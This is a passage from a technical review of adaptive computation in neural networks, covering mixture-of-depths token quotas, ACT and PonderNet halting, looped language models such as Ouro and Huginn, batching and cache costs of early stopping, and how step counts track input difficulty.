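The solution accepts the k tokens with the largest gains. Charging a price λ for each token and accepting every token with $g_i > \lambda$ selects the same tokens, provided λ lies between the k-th largest gain and the next one, which is the range of possible shadow prices.

A step penalty is the same for every text, whereas the shadow price under a quota varies from text to text. An invented example with two four-token passages compares a quota of two tokens per passage with a penalty of 0.035.

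| Passage | Gains from processing each token | Quota: tokens accepted | Quota: total gain | Price: tokens accepted | Price: total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.01 | 2 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Easy | 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.00 | 2 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Both | | 4 | 0.49 | 4 | 0.51 |

The quota corresponds to a price of 0.05 to 0.12 in the hard passage and 0.01 to 0.03 in the easy one. A single price for both passages moves one place from the easy passage to the hard one and achieves more with the same amount of computation. But this requires knowing that 0.035 is the price at which four tokens qualify, and that price changes as the network learns.

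A quota has a large advantage early in training. Extra steps bring only small gains at that stage, and if a fixed price exceeds those gains, the network learns to stop using the steps too soon. This probably happened to the ACT networks that Fojo and colleagues trained with a τ of 0.1. A quota's shadow price falls along with the gains, so the block keeps processing k tokens and learning from them. A quota is a disadvantage when a block turns out to be useless. Training can shrink the block's output towards zero, but the block will process its full quota until the designers remove it.

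In practice, the router ranks tokens by a score it learns only from accepted tokens, not by their gains as the argument assumes. The gains also depend on one another through attention. The comparison changes again when the model generates text, because a rule that admits every token with a value above 0.5 sets a fixed threshold on the score rather than a quota. The share of accepted tokens can then rise above or fall below 12.5% from one text to the next.

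### A price that adjusts to meet a quota

Designers can also combine a quota with a penalty by fixing the average amount of computation and adjusting the penalty until the model meets it. Raposo and colleagues added "no-op" experts, which do nothing, to a mixture-of-experts model so that the router could let a token skip the MLP. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) later described the same idea in a 560-billion-parameter language model. The router picks a fixed number of experts for every token, but some return their input unchanged, so a token uses less computation when the router picks more of these experts.

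Left alone, the model made too little use of the free experts, much as an exit gate trained on prediction loss alone runs every step. The designers therefore add a bias to each real expert's score and update it after every training step:

$$\Delta b_i = \mu\,(\text{target share of tokens} - \text{actual share}).$$

If tokens are sent to real experts too often, the biases of those experts fall and free experts are selected more often. The bias affects only the selection, not the weight of an expert's output, so it acts as a penalty on selecting real experts that grows while their use exceeds the target. *ID Balancing* (2026), which develops a related method, shows that in models without free experts this update has the form of the integral term in a feedback controller, which keeps adding up past errors until they vanish. LongCat-Flash also has a balancing loss with the same target ratio of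 real to free experts, so its training objective does depend to some extent on the amount of computation.

After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average settled at around eight real experts per token and stayed within 1% of the target. Use varied widely between tokens, with the standard deviation growing to three. Tokens activated between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, about 27 billion on average. In a smaller test at equal average computation, a model with free experts reached a lower validation loss than one that gave every token the same amount. This scheme can move computation from easy texts to hard ones, which a quota for each sequence cannot do. The drawback is that a constraint on the long-run average still permits short bursts of heavy use, as the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

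### Routing by attention

A learned router may not be needed to choose the tokens. In *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) worked with image classifiers, whose tokens are patches of a picture. They score each patch by the average attention it receives from all patches in the previous layer. This needs no extra parameters, and they do not multiply the block's output by the score, since there is no router to train.

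They converted trained classifiers to mixture-of-depths by restricting every second layer, then trained them further on ImageNet. As a baseline, they removed layers from the same classifiers until these used about as many operations as the mixture-of-depths versions. The table shows the accuracy in percent when restricted layers accept half the patches.

| Classifier | Fewer layers | Learned router | Attention routing |
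|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 71.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 78.0 | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| ViT-Base | 79.3 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| ViT-Large | 80.3 | 82.0 | 82.8 |

Attention routing performs best in every row. In the two smallest models, the learned router does worse than simply removing layers. Conversion puts a learned router at a disadvantage, because the router starts untrained and its scores rescale outputs that the rest of the network already relies on. The results do not show which method would do better in training from scratch. At a capacity of 12.5%, attention routing was ahead in three of the four models and marginally behind in ViT-Base.

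Gadhikar and colleagues also measured each patch's importance by how much removing it changes the original classifier's loss. Attention scores correlated strongly with this measure, while the learned router's scores sometimes correlated negatively. But the measure favours attention routing because it captures how much the network depends on the information in a patch, which is close to what attention scores measure, and not how much the patch would gain from another layer of processing.

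On three smaller image datasets, the advantage over removing layers largely disappeared. At a capacity of 12.5%, classifiers with fewer layers beat each kind of routing in 10 of 12 comparisons. On pictures of cars, DeiT-Tiny scored 85.1% with fewer layers, 78.3% with attention routing and 75.8% with a learned router. Leaving the first four layers unrestricted closed the gap on that dataset but required more computation. Attention routing would need changes to generate text, because only later tokens can then attend to a given token.

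Converting a trained language model to mixture-of-depths has not worked well either. *What Layers When* (2025) compares it with GateSkip, a method that adds small gates to each layer, after fine-tuning both to save 15% of the computation. On tasks in which the model had to write out its answer, GateSkip scored 36.7% on CommonsenseQA and 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and was more than four times as accurate as mixture-of-depths. The gap was much smaller on tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers, perhaps because routing errors add up over a long answer. The comparison comes from GateSkip's designers, and it is weak evidence about models that train with a quota from the start.

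### Mixture-of-Recursions

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the quota to looped transformers. Its model runs the first and last layers once and repeats the layers in between. With up to three loops, all tokens take the first, the highest-scoring two thirds take the second and one third take the third, so the average is two loops per token. Only tokens that took the previous loop can enter the next, so a token that skips one loop also skips the rest. A third of the tokens stop after each loop. Ouro's entropy reward also favours an even spread over steps, but it spreads the stopping probabilities of each single token, whereas *Mixture-of-Recursions* gives each token one definite stopping point and spreads those points evenly across tokens.

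The table compares models trained with the same budget of 1.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Accuracy is an average over six benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Validation loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 315 million | 20 billion | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Two loops for every token | 167 million | 20 billion | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| Up to two loops, by quota | 167 million | 27 billion | 2.751 | 43.1% |
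| Three loops for every token | 118 million | 20 billion | 2.847 | 41.5% |
| Up to three loops, by quota | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.793 | 42.6% |
| Up to three loops, chosen in advance for each token | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.916 | 40.0% |

Routing lets a model train on more text with the same amount of computation, but this explains only part of the improvement. When Bae and colleagues trained each model on 20 billion tokens, the three-loop model with a quota reached a loss of 2.825 with a third fewer operations than the model that gave every token three loops, which reached 2.847. The reason for the lower loss is uncertain, because the routed model also multiplies its updates by the router's score and lets tokens attend only to others that are still active. With up to two loops and the same text, the routed model beat the standard transformer while using 25% fewer operations and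 19% less training time.

In the last row of the table, the router sets the number of loops for each token before the first loop. This avoids dependence on later tokens but needs a balancing loss to spread the tokens over the three depths, and the tokens often remained unbalanced for nearly half the training. This version had the highest loss of all. For the versions with a quota, Bae and colleagues compared the two remedies for generating text that Raposo and colleagues had tested, and got the opposite ranking. With otherwise equal routers, the validation loss was 2.882 with the auxiliary loss and 2.889 with the separate predictor, a difference too small to show which remedy is better.

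Further runs compared standard models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with routed versions that had about a third as many. The routed version was worse at the smallest size. From 360 million upwards, it matched or often beat the standard model, mainly at low and middle training budgets. The runs went no higher than 1.7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about models of the size companies deploy.

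The quota in Mixture-of-Recursions is also hard to change after training. The auxiliary loss pushes the scores of accepted tokens close to 1 and those of skipped tokens close to 0, so moving the threshold changes which tokens are accepted in only a few cases. In Ouro, by contrast, users can trade accuracy for computation by moving the exit threshold.

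## Predicted steps, steps run and steps paid for

Graves described in a footnote how his recurrent networks learned to "cheat" a penalty on expected steps, lowering it without computing less. The halting score was just below the threshold after the first step, dropped to zero for several steps and then rose high enough to stop the network.

Suppose the score is 0.98 after step one, 0 after steps two to nine, and 1 after step ten. The running total stays at 0.98, just short of Graves's threshold of 0.99, so the network runs all ten steps. Read as conditional stopping probabilities, the same scores put a probability of 0.98 on step one and 0.02 on step ten. The expected number of steps is

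$$0.98\times 1 + 0.02\times 10 = 1.18 .$$

The penalty therefore counts only 1.18 steps, while the hardware computes ten. The tenth state has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but it still dominates if the network makes it more than 49 times as large as the first. Figurnov and colleagues also described this loophole. ACT's ponder cost closes it by including the number of steps run, and comes to 10.02 for the same scores.

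### Averages and percentiles

Language models can show a similar gap without enlarging any state. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) measured it in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, using models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters that they pretrained from scratch at Apple. Each model repeats a block of layers up to eight times, with a few ordinary layers before and after the loop. A halting unit produces PonderNet-style stopping probabilities, and a KL term pulls them towards a geometric prior with a mean of 3.1 steps.

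The study separates three counts that papers on adaptive computation often treat as one. Expected steps are the average number of steps that the stopping probabilities imply. Steps run are the steps a token takes before the exit rule stops it. Steps paid for are the steps a batch of tokens runs together, and their number depends on the last token to stop.

The exit rule, like Ouro's, stops a token once its accumulated stopping probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. The token therefore stops at a percentile of the distribution, which can be far from the average. For example, one token might stop after step three or step four with equal probability, and another after step one with probability 0.64 and after step eight with probability 0.36. Both average about 3.5 steps, but at a 90% threshold the first runs four steps and the second runs eight. At that threshold, any token with more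 than 10% of its probability on the last step runs to the limit, however low its average.

Most tokens in the models trained with a mixture loss were like the second one. At 370 million parameters, the halting unit predicted an average of 3.74 steps, but tokens ran an average of 7.76. At the other sizes, it predicted 3.6 to 3.8 steps and tokens ran 7.6 to 7.9. A distribution that matched the halting prior would reach 90% at step six, so training had moved additional probability to the last steps.

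A lower threshold stops tokens sooner but makes the predictions worse. The next table shows this for the 370-million-parameter model, in bits per byte (the cross-entropy in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so lower is better). The comparison is a model of the same size without a halting unit, trained with a random number of steps and run at a fixed depth. Its values at fractional numbers of steps are interpolated.

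| Threshold | Steps run | Mixture-loss model | Random-depth model, same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.76 | 1.081 | 1.088 |
| 80% | 6.69 | 1.097 | 1.089 |
| 70% | 5.47 | 1.138 | 1.090 |
| 50% | 3.02 | 1.276 | 1.108 |

The random-depth model is better once the halting unit saves more than about one step. Stopping after three steps makes the mixture-loss model worse by most of the 0.24 bits per byte that separate the smallest and largest models in the study. PonderNet's random stop makes the steps run equal the expected steps by design, but with it the mixture-loss model is still 0.20 bits per byte worse than the random-depth model at 3.76 steps.

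### What the mixture loss leaves untrained

In these models, the mixture loss scores only the prediction that the final layers make from the average of all eight states. A token that stops early has only the states computed so far, and training never scored a prediction from any of them alone. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by running all eight steps but giving the final layers only the eighth state. Predictions were 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte worse at every model size, although the model had skipped no computation, while models trained with a per-step loss got no worse.

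Early stopping could also have failed because it leaves fewer states to average. To check this, Wu and colleagues took models trained with the per-step loss and had them predict from the average of the states up to the stop. Those models still outperformed the random-depth model, so averaging fewer states was not the cause.

Scoring every step is still not enough. Wu and colleagues combined both losses at three values of β, the weight on the halting prior, and then made every token stop after one step. The table gives the results in bits per byte.

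| Model | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million, mixture loss | 1.81 | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| 140 million, per-step loss | 1.71 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 370 million, mixture loss | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.64 |
| 370 million, per-step loss | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.12 |

The random-depth models score 1.38 and 1.22 after one step, so only a per-step loss combined with a strong prior beats them. With the mixture loss, a stronger prior makes almost no difference or slightly worsens the prediction.

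Training with the per-step loss requires the prior to counter a feedback effect. The same effect makes Ouro's exit gate collapse onto the last step when there is no entropy reward. With a weak prior, the smaller model's expected steps rose from about 3 to 5.6 within 9,000 updates. At 370 million parameters, tokens ran more than six of the eight steps even with a threshold as low as 5%. A strong prior keeps probability on the early steps, so those steps presumably continue to be trained, though Wu and colleagues did not test that mechanism directly.

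They repeated the test on a second collection of text, using 140-million-parameter models and one run per setting. When tokens stopped after two to four steps, the stronger prior again improved the per-step model, by 0.32 to 0.34 bits per byte, and left the mixture-loss model almost unchanged. When tokens stopped after one step, however, both models improved by similar amounts.

The strong prior can also reduce what later steps contribute. In the 140-million-parameter models trained with the per-step loss, the score after all eight steps worsened from 1.204 to 1.215 and then 1.226 as β rose, though the 370-million-parameter models showed no steady trend. At a β of 1, nearly every token stopped after the same step, so the halting unit no longer distinguished between tokens. In models with a limit of 16 steps and a β of 0.1, the last ten steps improved the prediction by less than 0.001 bits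 per byte, compared with 0.024 in a random-depth model.

### Varying ACT's ponder weight

With ACT, a low ponder cost means few steps per token, but a weight at which some tokens take more steps than others is much harder to find. Wu and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter ACT models with seven values of the weight τ, from 0.0001 to 1. At 0.0001 and 0.003, nearly every token ran all eight steps. At 0.1, 0.3 and 1, every token stopped after the first step at any threshold up to 95%, and the loss was about 0.05 bits per byte higher than at 0.0001.

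The number of steps varied between tokens only at τ values of 0.01 and 0.03, and even there the useful saving was only about one and a half steps out of eight. At a τ of 0.03, a model averaging 6.8 steps was 0.009 bits per byte better than the random-depth model, but at 5.5 steps it was 0.026 worse. The sweep has no values between 0.03 and 0.1, which might give a better compromise, and the four highest values have only one run each. But the collapse to one step at a τ of 0.1 matches what Fojo and colleagues saw on parity and addition.

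### Waiting for the slowest token

With the per-step loss and a β of 0.1, tokens stop early without a large loss of quality. The next table uses a threshold of 30%. This is a low percentile, so the steps run are fewer than the expected steps. The lead is the model's improvement over the random-depth model in bits per byte, first at the steps its tokens run and then at the steps paid for in a batch of 32 texts.

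| Model size | Expected steps | Steps run | Steps paid for | Lead at steps run | Lead at steps paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| 370 million | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 770 million | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 | 0.025 | 0.003 |

A server usually generates many texts at once, computing the next token of each in a single pass. The pass cannot finish until every token has had the steps it needs. If 5% of tokens need more than five steps, independently of one another, a batch of 32 contains at least one such token 81% of the time. The other tokens keep running with the batch even though their predictions are already settled.

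The delay reduced the speed-up from running fewer steps. With 32 texts, the 370-million-parameter model generated tokens 1.62 times as fast as it did when running all eight steps. At a fixed depth equal to the average number of steps it ran, it would have been 2.25 times as fast. With a single text, there is hardly any wait, and the speed-ups were 2.08 and 2.17 respectively. The delay is worst when processing a prompt, because a prompt of 2,048 tokens goes through the model in one pass and some token nearly always needs many steps. The speed-up there was 1.18, compared with 1.96 at the fixed depth.

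Ouro has the same problem. On the 2.6-billion-parameter version, a threshold of 50% leaves prediction quality almost unchanged, and tokens run 3.55 of the four steps on average, or 11% fewer. A batch of 32 tokens runs 3.96 steps, or 1% fewer. Lowering the threshold to 5% reduces the average to 2.44 steps per token and worsens prediction by about 0.018 bits per byte, but a batch of 32 still runs 3.61 steps, and a batch of 2,048 runs 3.98. These figures come from simulations of a shared pass.

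Removing stopped tokens from the batch before each step lets the remaining ones run alone, but Wu and colleagues found that this slowed generation. With 32 texts, it ran at 84% to 87% of the speed of leaving the stopped tokens in place and waiting for the rest, because a step takes about as long for a few tokens as for 32, and sorting the tokens adds work. In simulated passes of 65,536 tokens, with depths assigned artificially, removing stopped tokens came within 1% to 9% of the throughput at a fixed depth equal to the average. The benefit therefore depends on having enough tokens left to keep the processor busy.

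### Missing keys and values

Generating one text at a time avoids the wait but creates a problem for self-attention. At each step, the model computes keys and values for a token and stores them in a cache. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant information, which the values contain. If a token stops after step three, the cache lacks its keys and values for steps four to eight, which a later token that runs longer would normally use.

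With those entries missing, the per-step models were 0.028 to 0.043 bits per byte worse than the random-depth model at the same number of steps. With every entry available, they had been 0.021 to 0.025 better. Wu and colleagues then filled each gap with the token's keys and values from its last completed step. This took no measurable time and restored most of the lead, bringing it to between 0.019 and 0.022 bits per byte. A check that generated the cache token by token on 64 texts gave similar results.

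Another way to fill the gaps is to compute the missing keys and values of every later layer from the stopped token's final state. At 370 and 770 million parameters, this did worse than leaving the entries out, perhaps because the layers never received such a frozen state in training. Reusing old entries may not work elsewhere. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model at a 5% threshold, it did no better than leaving them out for all tokens except the first. Wu and colleagues did not try training with the gaps in place, as *CHASE* had done with looped Mamba models.

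With the gaps filled, a halting unit can bring a real gain when a model generates a single text. At 370 million parameters and a threshold of 30%, the model with the halting unit generated text about as fast as the random-depth model running three steps, and its predictions were 0.013 bits per byte better. At a threshold of 5%, it was about 1.3 times as fast, and its predictions were 0.006 bits per byte worse.

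### A model trained for one depth

The random-depth model is a weak baseline at low depths because only about 4% of the text sequences in its training were given three or fewer steps. When Wu and colleagues retrained the smallest random-depth model with about 43% of sequences at three or fewer, the per-step model's lead at the number of steps it ran shrank from 0.021 to 0.006 bits per byte. That lead also combines the effects of predicting well at every depth and of choosing sensibly which tokens get more steps. Their shuffling test separates the two.

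A stricter test compares the per-step model with one trained to run the same number of steps every time. At 370 and 770 million parameters, the per-step model tied with a model trained for three steps when forced to run three, and was slightly worse than a model trained for five when forced to run five. Wu and colleagues also considered a server that splits its passes between two fixed-depth models to match the per-step model's average steps paid for with 32 texts. The per-step model did not beat this arrangement at any size.

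Its advantage is that one set of parameters works at many depths. By contrast, the smallest model trained at a depth of three steps scored 1.224 at that depth, but 1.321 at four steps and 1.691 at two. An operator who wants to change the depth after training would need several such models and the memory to hold them.

A halting unit could also gain little in these experiments. At 140 million parameters, a model trained for three steps was 0.019 bits per byte worse than one trained for eight. If stopping early cannot give better predictions than running every step, no halting unit that averages three steps can beat the three-step model by more than that gap. Wu and colleagues propose measuring the gap before training a halting unit. For their 370-million-parameter model, they estimate that a halting unit could beat the random-depth model by at most about 0.03 for a single text and 0.01 for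 a batch of 32.

They acknowledge that this conclusion applies to models that gain little from depth. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro improves by 0.318 bits per byte between 2.44 steps and four, over fifteen times the improvement in their own models between three steps and eight. At a threshold of 5%, Ouro's gate beats a fixed depth with the same average number of steps by 0.30 bits per byte. When the fixed depth is instead matched to the steps of computation required to process 32 tokens together, the lead falls to 0.012, and with 2,048 tokens the fixed depth is better by 0.016.

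The study is also limited in scale, with per-step models of at most 770 million parameters. Its main comparisons use prediction loss because the differences on downstream tasks were too small to separate the models. It did not test a more elaborate batching method that gives a stopped token's place to a token from another text.

### Refilling the batch

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) built such a system in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*. Before every step, a scheduler removes the tokens that have stopped, computes their predictions and fills the free places in the batch with the next tokens of the same texts or with new requests. In one recorded pass, 29 tokens were on their first step, one was on its second and 34 were on their fourth. They could run together because every step of a looped model uses the same parameters. An ordinary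 transformer can't do this because each depth has its own layers.

Refilling helps most with small and medium batches, where loading the model's parameters from memory takes up much of each step. Removing half the tokens from such a batch saves little time, and replacing them adds little. The scheduler also can't assemble the next batch until it has determined which tokens will leave, and this wait would leave the processor idle. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore trained a gate that predicts each stop one step ahead, with no loss of accuracy, although every token must then run for at least two steps.

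The possible speed-up depends on the average steps run. If nearly all the computation is inside the loop, a limit of four steps and an average of 2.5 allow generation to run at most 4/2.5 = 1.6 times as fast. The method does not shorten prompt processing. If prompts take a share α of the time and generation becomes S times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)/S}.$$

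With α at 20% and S at 1.6, the result is 1.43. In the tests, prompts took between 3.7% and 36% of the time.

On the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, continuous depth batching produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as running every token for four steps, which was 96% to 99% of the estimated maximum for the chosen thresholds. The second test model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, runs two ordinary layers before a four-layer loop and two after it. Refilling takes a lot of computation because of those ordinary layers, and Huginn ran faster when the scheduler only removed stopped tokens, without refilling. It then reached 1.30 to 1.37 times the full-depth speed, or 83% to 96% of the estimated maximum.

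These results show a workable way to avoid the wait for the slowest token, at least on a single processor with enough requests to fill the free places. Tokens still stop at the same step, so the number of steps run limits the saving. The two studies disagree about how early Ouro can stop. Schwethelm and colleagues found that the smaller version kept its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, down to an average of about 2.5 steps. Wu and colleagues used a stricter measure, prediction loss, and found that the larger version needs 3.55 steps, which would cap the speed-up at about 1.13 times.

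Another weakness of the Ouro timings is that they use a compact cache the model was not trained for. Each step overwrites the keys and values of the previous one, which also solves the problem of missing entries. Huginn works well with this cache, but Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K at full depth fell from 78.1% to 0.2%. This did not affect the timings, because the speed tests replayed stopping decisions recorded in advance. Getting both the speed and the accuracy would require either retraining Ouro or using a cache four times as large and spending some extra time copying entries. A later engine that uses some of the same ideas does copy a stopped token's entries forward, but *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) runs Ouro on it at a fixed four steps, so it does not test whether early stopping saves time.

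### Separate depths for prompts and answers

Another solution is to give all tokens of one kind the same depth instead of deciding separately when each token stops. In *Not All Loops Cost the Same*, Du, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set one number of steps for prompt tokens and a higher number for generated tokens. The last prompt token also gets the higher number, because it produces the first word of the answer. The other prompt tokens all stop after the same step, so the system can remove them together without waiting for one that runs unpredictably long.

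Running fewer steps on prompts than on answers reduces work that continuous depth batching does not. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test with long prompts and short answers, the prompts for one looped model averaged 796 tokens and the answers fewer than five. Prompt tokens accounted for over 99% of the layer computations. Running Huginn with 16 steps for prompts and 32 for answers gave 1.87 times the throughput of using 32 steps for both, and accuracy fell by 0.09 percentage points.

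Part of that gain came from comparing against a baseline that used more steps than necessary. Running every token for 20 steps was about as accurate, and giving tokens separate depths was only 19% faster than that. With a looped version of the language model OLMo, the fastest setting that met the accuracy requirement was four steps for all tokens, instead of the 32 used in training. This setting needed no halting unit or separate depths, and it lowered accuracy by 0.54 percentage points.

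## Which inputs get more steps

A model that averages three steps per token may give the extra steps to inputs that are hard to predict, or to inputs whose predictions improve with more processing. These groups overlap only partly, since a random serial number is very hard to predict but no amount of computation will help. Researchers have often found that step counts rise with difficulty, but the evidence that steps go where they are most useful is mixed. There is also little evidence that a network with a halting unit learns the fastest way to solve its task.

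### Tasks of known difficulty

Graves built four artificial tasks whose difficulty he could vary, and trained 20 networks at each value of the time penalty τ. In the parity task, each input had 64 entries, of which between 1 and 64 were non-zero. Without ACT, networks got nearly 40% of the answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. At intermediate values of τ, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of non-zero entries. When τ was too high, the number of steps was about the same for every input, and errors rose sharply with difficulty.

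In the addition task, the number of steps also increased roughly linearly with the number of digits. At the highest values of τ, each extra digit added about one step, as Graves expected of an efficient version of long addition. These networks also learned the task from fewer examples than networks with a lower penalty, the reverse of what he saw on parity.

The sorting task came closer to an ordinary sequence problem. The network read 2 to 15 random numbers one at a time and then listed their positions in ascending order. ACT cut the error from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation as those without it. In the sequences Graves plotted, most of the extra steps came near the end of the input, when the network had almost all the numbers it needed to compare. Efficient sorting methods need on the order of N log N operations for N numbers, so the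 work per number should grow in proportion to log N. In the better networks, steps per input did grow more slowly than the length of the list, but Graves could not tell whether the growth was logarithmic.

The logic task produced the clearest mismatch between steps and difficulty. Each input listed one to ten logic gates, which are operations such as AND that turn two true-or-false values into one. The network had to apply them in order, each to the two most recent values, and carry the result to the next input. Networks without ACT made a mistake in at least 20% of the sequences, while those with a τ of 0.01 or less made almost none. The step count rose gradually between five and ten gates, as expected, but some networks took more than ten steps on the easiest inputs, which had only one gate.

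### More work in each step

On parity, networks with a low τ reached correct answers with widely varying numbers of steps. Graves speculated that a higher τ leads a network to do more in each step, computing the parity of a larger chunk of the input at once and then combining the results. Ignoring the work of combining, a network that handles 4 entries per step needs 4 steps for 16 entries and 16 steps for 64, while one that handles 16 entries per step needs 1 step for 16 entries and 4 steps for 64. This would explain why the step count generally rose more steeply with difficulty at lower values of τ.

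The logic task offers some support. Many of the networks with the lowest τ settled at five or six steps per input, which is about one step per gate, since inputs had 5.5 gates on average. Among networks that took only one step, because they had no ACT or too high a τ, error rates rose sharply once an input had more than five gates. Graves suggested that five might be the longest run of gates that a network could learn as a single operation. Longer runs are harder to learn because there are many more of them. Ten types of gate can form 100 different pairs and 100,000 different sequences of five.

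Graves presented chunking as speculation, based on step counts and error rates. Some networks may instead have kept running after finishing the useful work, because the penalty for extra steps was small. At a τ of 0.0001, the lowest value he tried, ten superfluous steps add only 0.001 to the loss. Idle steps would explain ten steps on a single gate more easily than chunking does, but they would not explain why low-τ networks add more steps for each extra parity entry. Some of those networks also needed far more steps once an input had more than about 32 non-zero entries, which he took as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. One could test the chunking hypothesis directly by checking which partial result the network's state contains after each step.

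### Where networks pause in text

Real text has no built-in measure of difficulty, so researchers compare step counts with the model's own uncertainty or with features of the text. For his fifth task, Graves trained networks to predict Wikipedia text one byte at a time. ACT made little difference to accuracy, and the networks took few extra steps. They consistently took more steps at spaces between words, though, and more still at commas and full stops. Step counts also rose at the opening brackets of markup tags.

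A space nearly always follows a comma or a full stop, so the pauses at punctuation are not explained by a difficult next character. If the extra steps help at all, they must help with later characters. ACT's training can reward this because its gradient includes the effect on later predictions. Graves speculated that the network was using the pause to predict the next word or clause.

By contrast, the network took no extra steps on two ID numbers in the same data, although it was highly uncertain about their digits and predicted them badly. Here the number of steps depended on how useful more computation was rather than how hard the digits were to predict, and Graves hoped that step counts might help to distinguish structure from noise. This observation comes from one passage processed by one network, so it doesn't show how often networks behave this way.

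Dehghani and colleagues averaged the step counts of their Universal Transformer on the bAbI question-answering tasks. Each position in the model's input held a whole sentence, so the halting unit set the number of steps for each fact in the story.

| Facts needed to answer the question | Average steps per position | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | ±0.8 |
| Two | 3.1 | ±1.1 |
| Three | 3.8 | ±2.2 |

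The average number of steps rises with the number of facts a task requires, and so does the variation. In the three-fact tasks, many positions stopped after one or two steps while a few continued for much longer. Dehghani and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to ignore irrelevant facts. However, stories that required three facts were also much longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of length. Stories of equal length that needed different numbers of facts would be a better test.

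Mixture-of-depths fixes how many tokens each restricted block processes, so its routers decide only which ones. Raposo and colleagues found that some tokens entered every restricted block while others skipped blocks whenever possible. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the model's next-token predictions tend to be more uncertain for tokens processed by more blocks, but they give no figures for the strength of this relationship.

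They also argue that the routers must learn more than difficulty, because later tokens cannot attend to a token in a block it skipped. A token may therefore need processing because later predictions depend on it, even if the token right after it is easy to predict. The full stops in the Wikipedia experiment may be a similar case. Step counts that perfectly matched the uncertainty of the next prediction would not necessarily be ideal, because they would ignore a token's effect on later predictions.

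### Mazes and contours beyond the training range

*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a halting unit would add steps for images harder than any in training. It combined ACT with several recurrent image networks, using one stopping decision for each whole image.

The first task, PathFinder, shows two long, broken contours among shorter distractors, and the network must decide whether two dots lie at the ends of the same contour. The network was trained on contours of 9, 14 and 18 segments, and the harder tests used 21 and 24. In the second task, the network marks the route through a maze, and an answer counts only if every pixel is right. It was trained on mazes of 9×9 and 15×15 cells, and the harder tests used 19×19 and 25×25.

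Steps increased with difficulty in both tasks. In PathFinder, contours of nine segments typically took four to six steps, while LocRNN, the network with the best results, took nine steps on most contours of 21 or 24 segments. Longer contours probably take more steps because information spreads only a limited distance across the image in each step. Image size cannot explain the increase, since PathFinder images were the same size at all three training levels. On the larger mazes, the step count correlated strongly with the length of the correct route.

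The next table shows percent accuracy on the harder tests. Guessing would score 50 on contours and 0 on mazes. hConvGRU is an earlier recurrent network, which Veerabadran and colleagues ran without a halting unit.

| Network and stopping rule | 21 segments | 24 segments | 19×19 maze | 25×25 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN, ACT | 92.9 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 50.0 |
| ConvGRU, ACT | 82.6 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 46.9 |
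| Recurrent ResNet, ACT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| hConvGRU, same number of steps as in training | 64.2 | 58.4 | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| hConvGRU, stops when its state settles | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 21.4 |

The two hConvGRU rows give some evidence that extra steps can matter. Letting the network run until its state barely changed raised its accuracy on 19×19 mazes from 16% to 50%. But the same rule reduced its accuracy on contours to chance, and only one of three training runs had learned that task. The best ACT networks did better than either version, but they also had a different architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of ACT. The recurrent ResNet also had ACT but learned neither task, so the extra steps a halting unit can provide help only if the repeated block learns to use them.

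Running longer did not fully compensate for the added difficulty. LocRNN still failed on half of the largest mazes and about one in seven of the longest contours. PonderNet did better on parity, with almost perfect accuracy on inputs beyond its training range. In the PathFinder comparison, the network ran for nine steps on the hardest contours, which was more than it needed for easy images but within the 12 steps allowed during training.

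### Giving the same steps to random tokens

Step counts can rise with difficulty without improving the predictions, so Wu and colleagues tested whether it matters which tokens get more steps. They recorded how many steps each token ran in their smallest per-step model, which has 140 million parameters, at an exit threshold of 30%. They then shuffled these step counts randomly among the tokens, keeping the total number of steps the same.

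Assigning the steps to tokens at random raised the loss from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte, an increase of about 0.008. The increase ranged from 0.0079 to 0.0086 across the three trained models and hardly varied between twenty random assignments. At the same number of steps, the model with its own assignment was about 0.021 bits per byte better than the random-depth model. Giving the right tokens more steps accounts for roughly two-fifths of that lead. The rest comes from the model's ability to predict well at many depths, whichever tokens get the steps.

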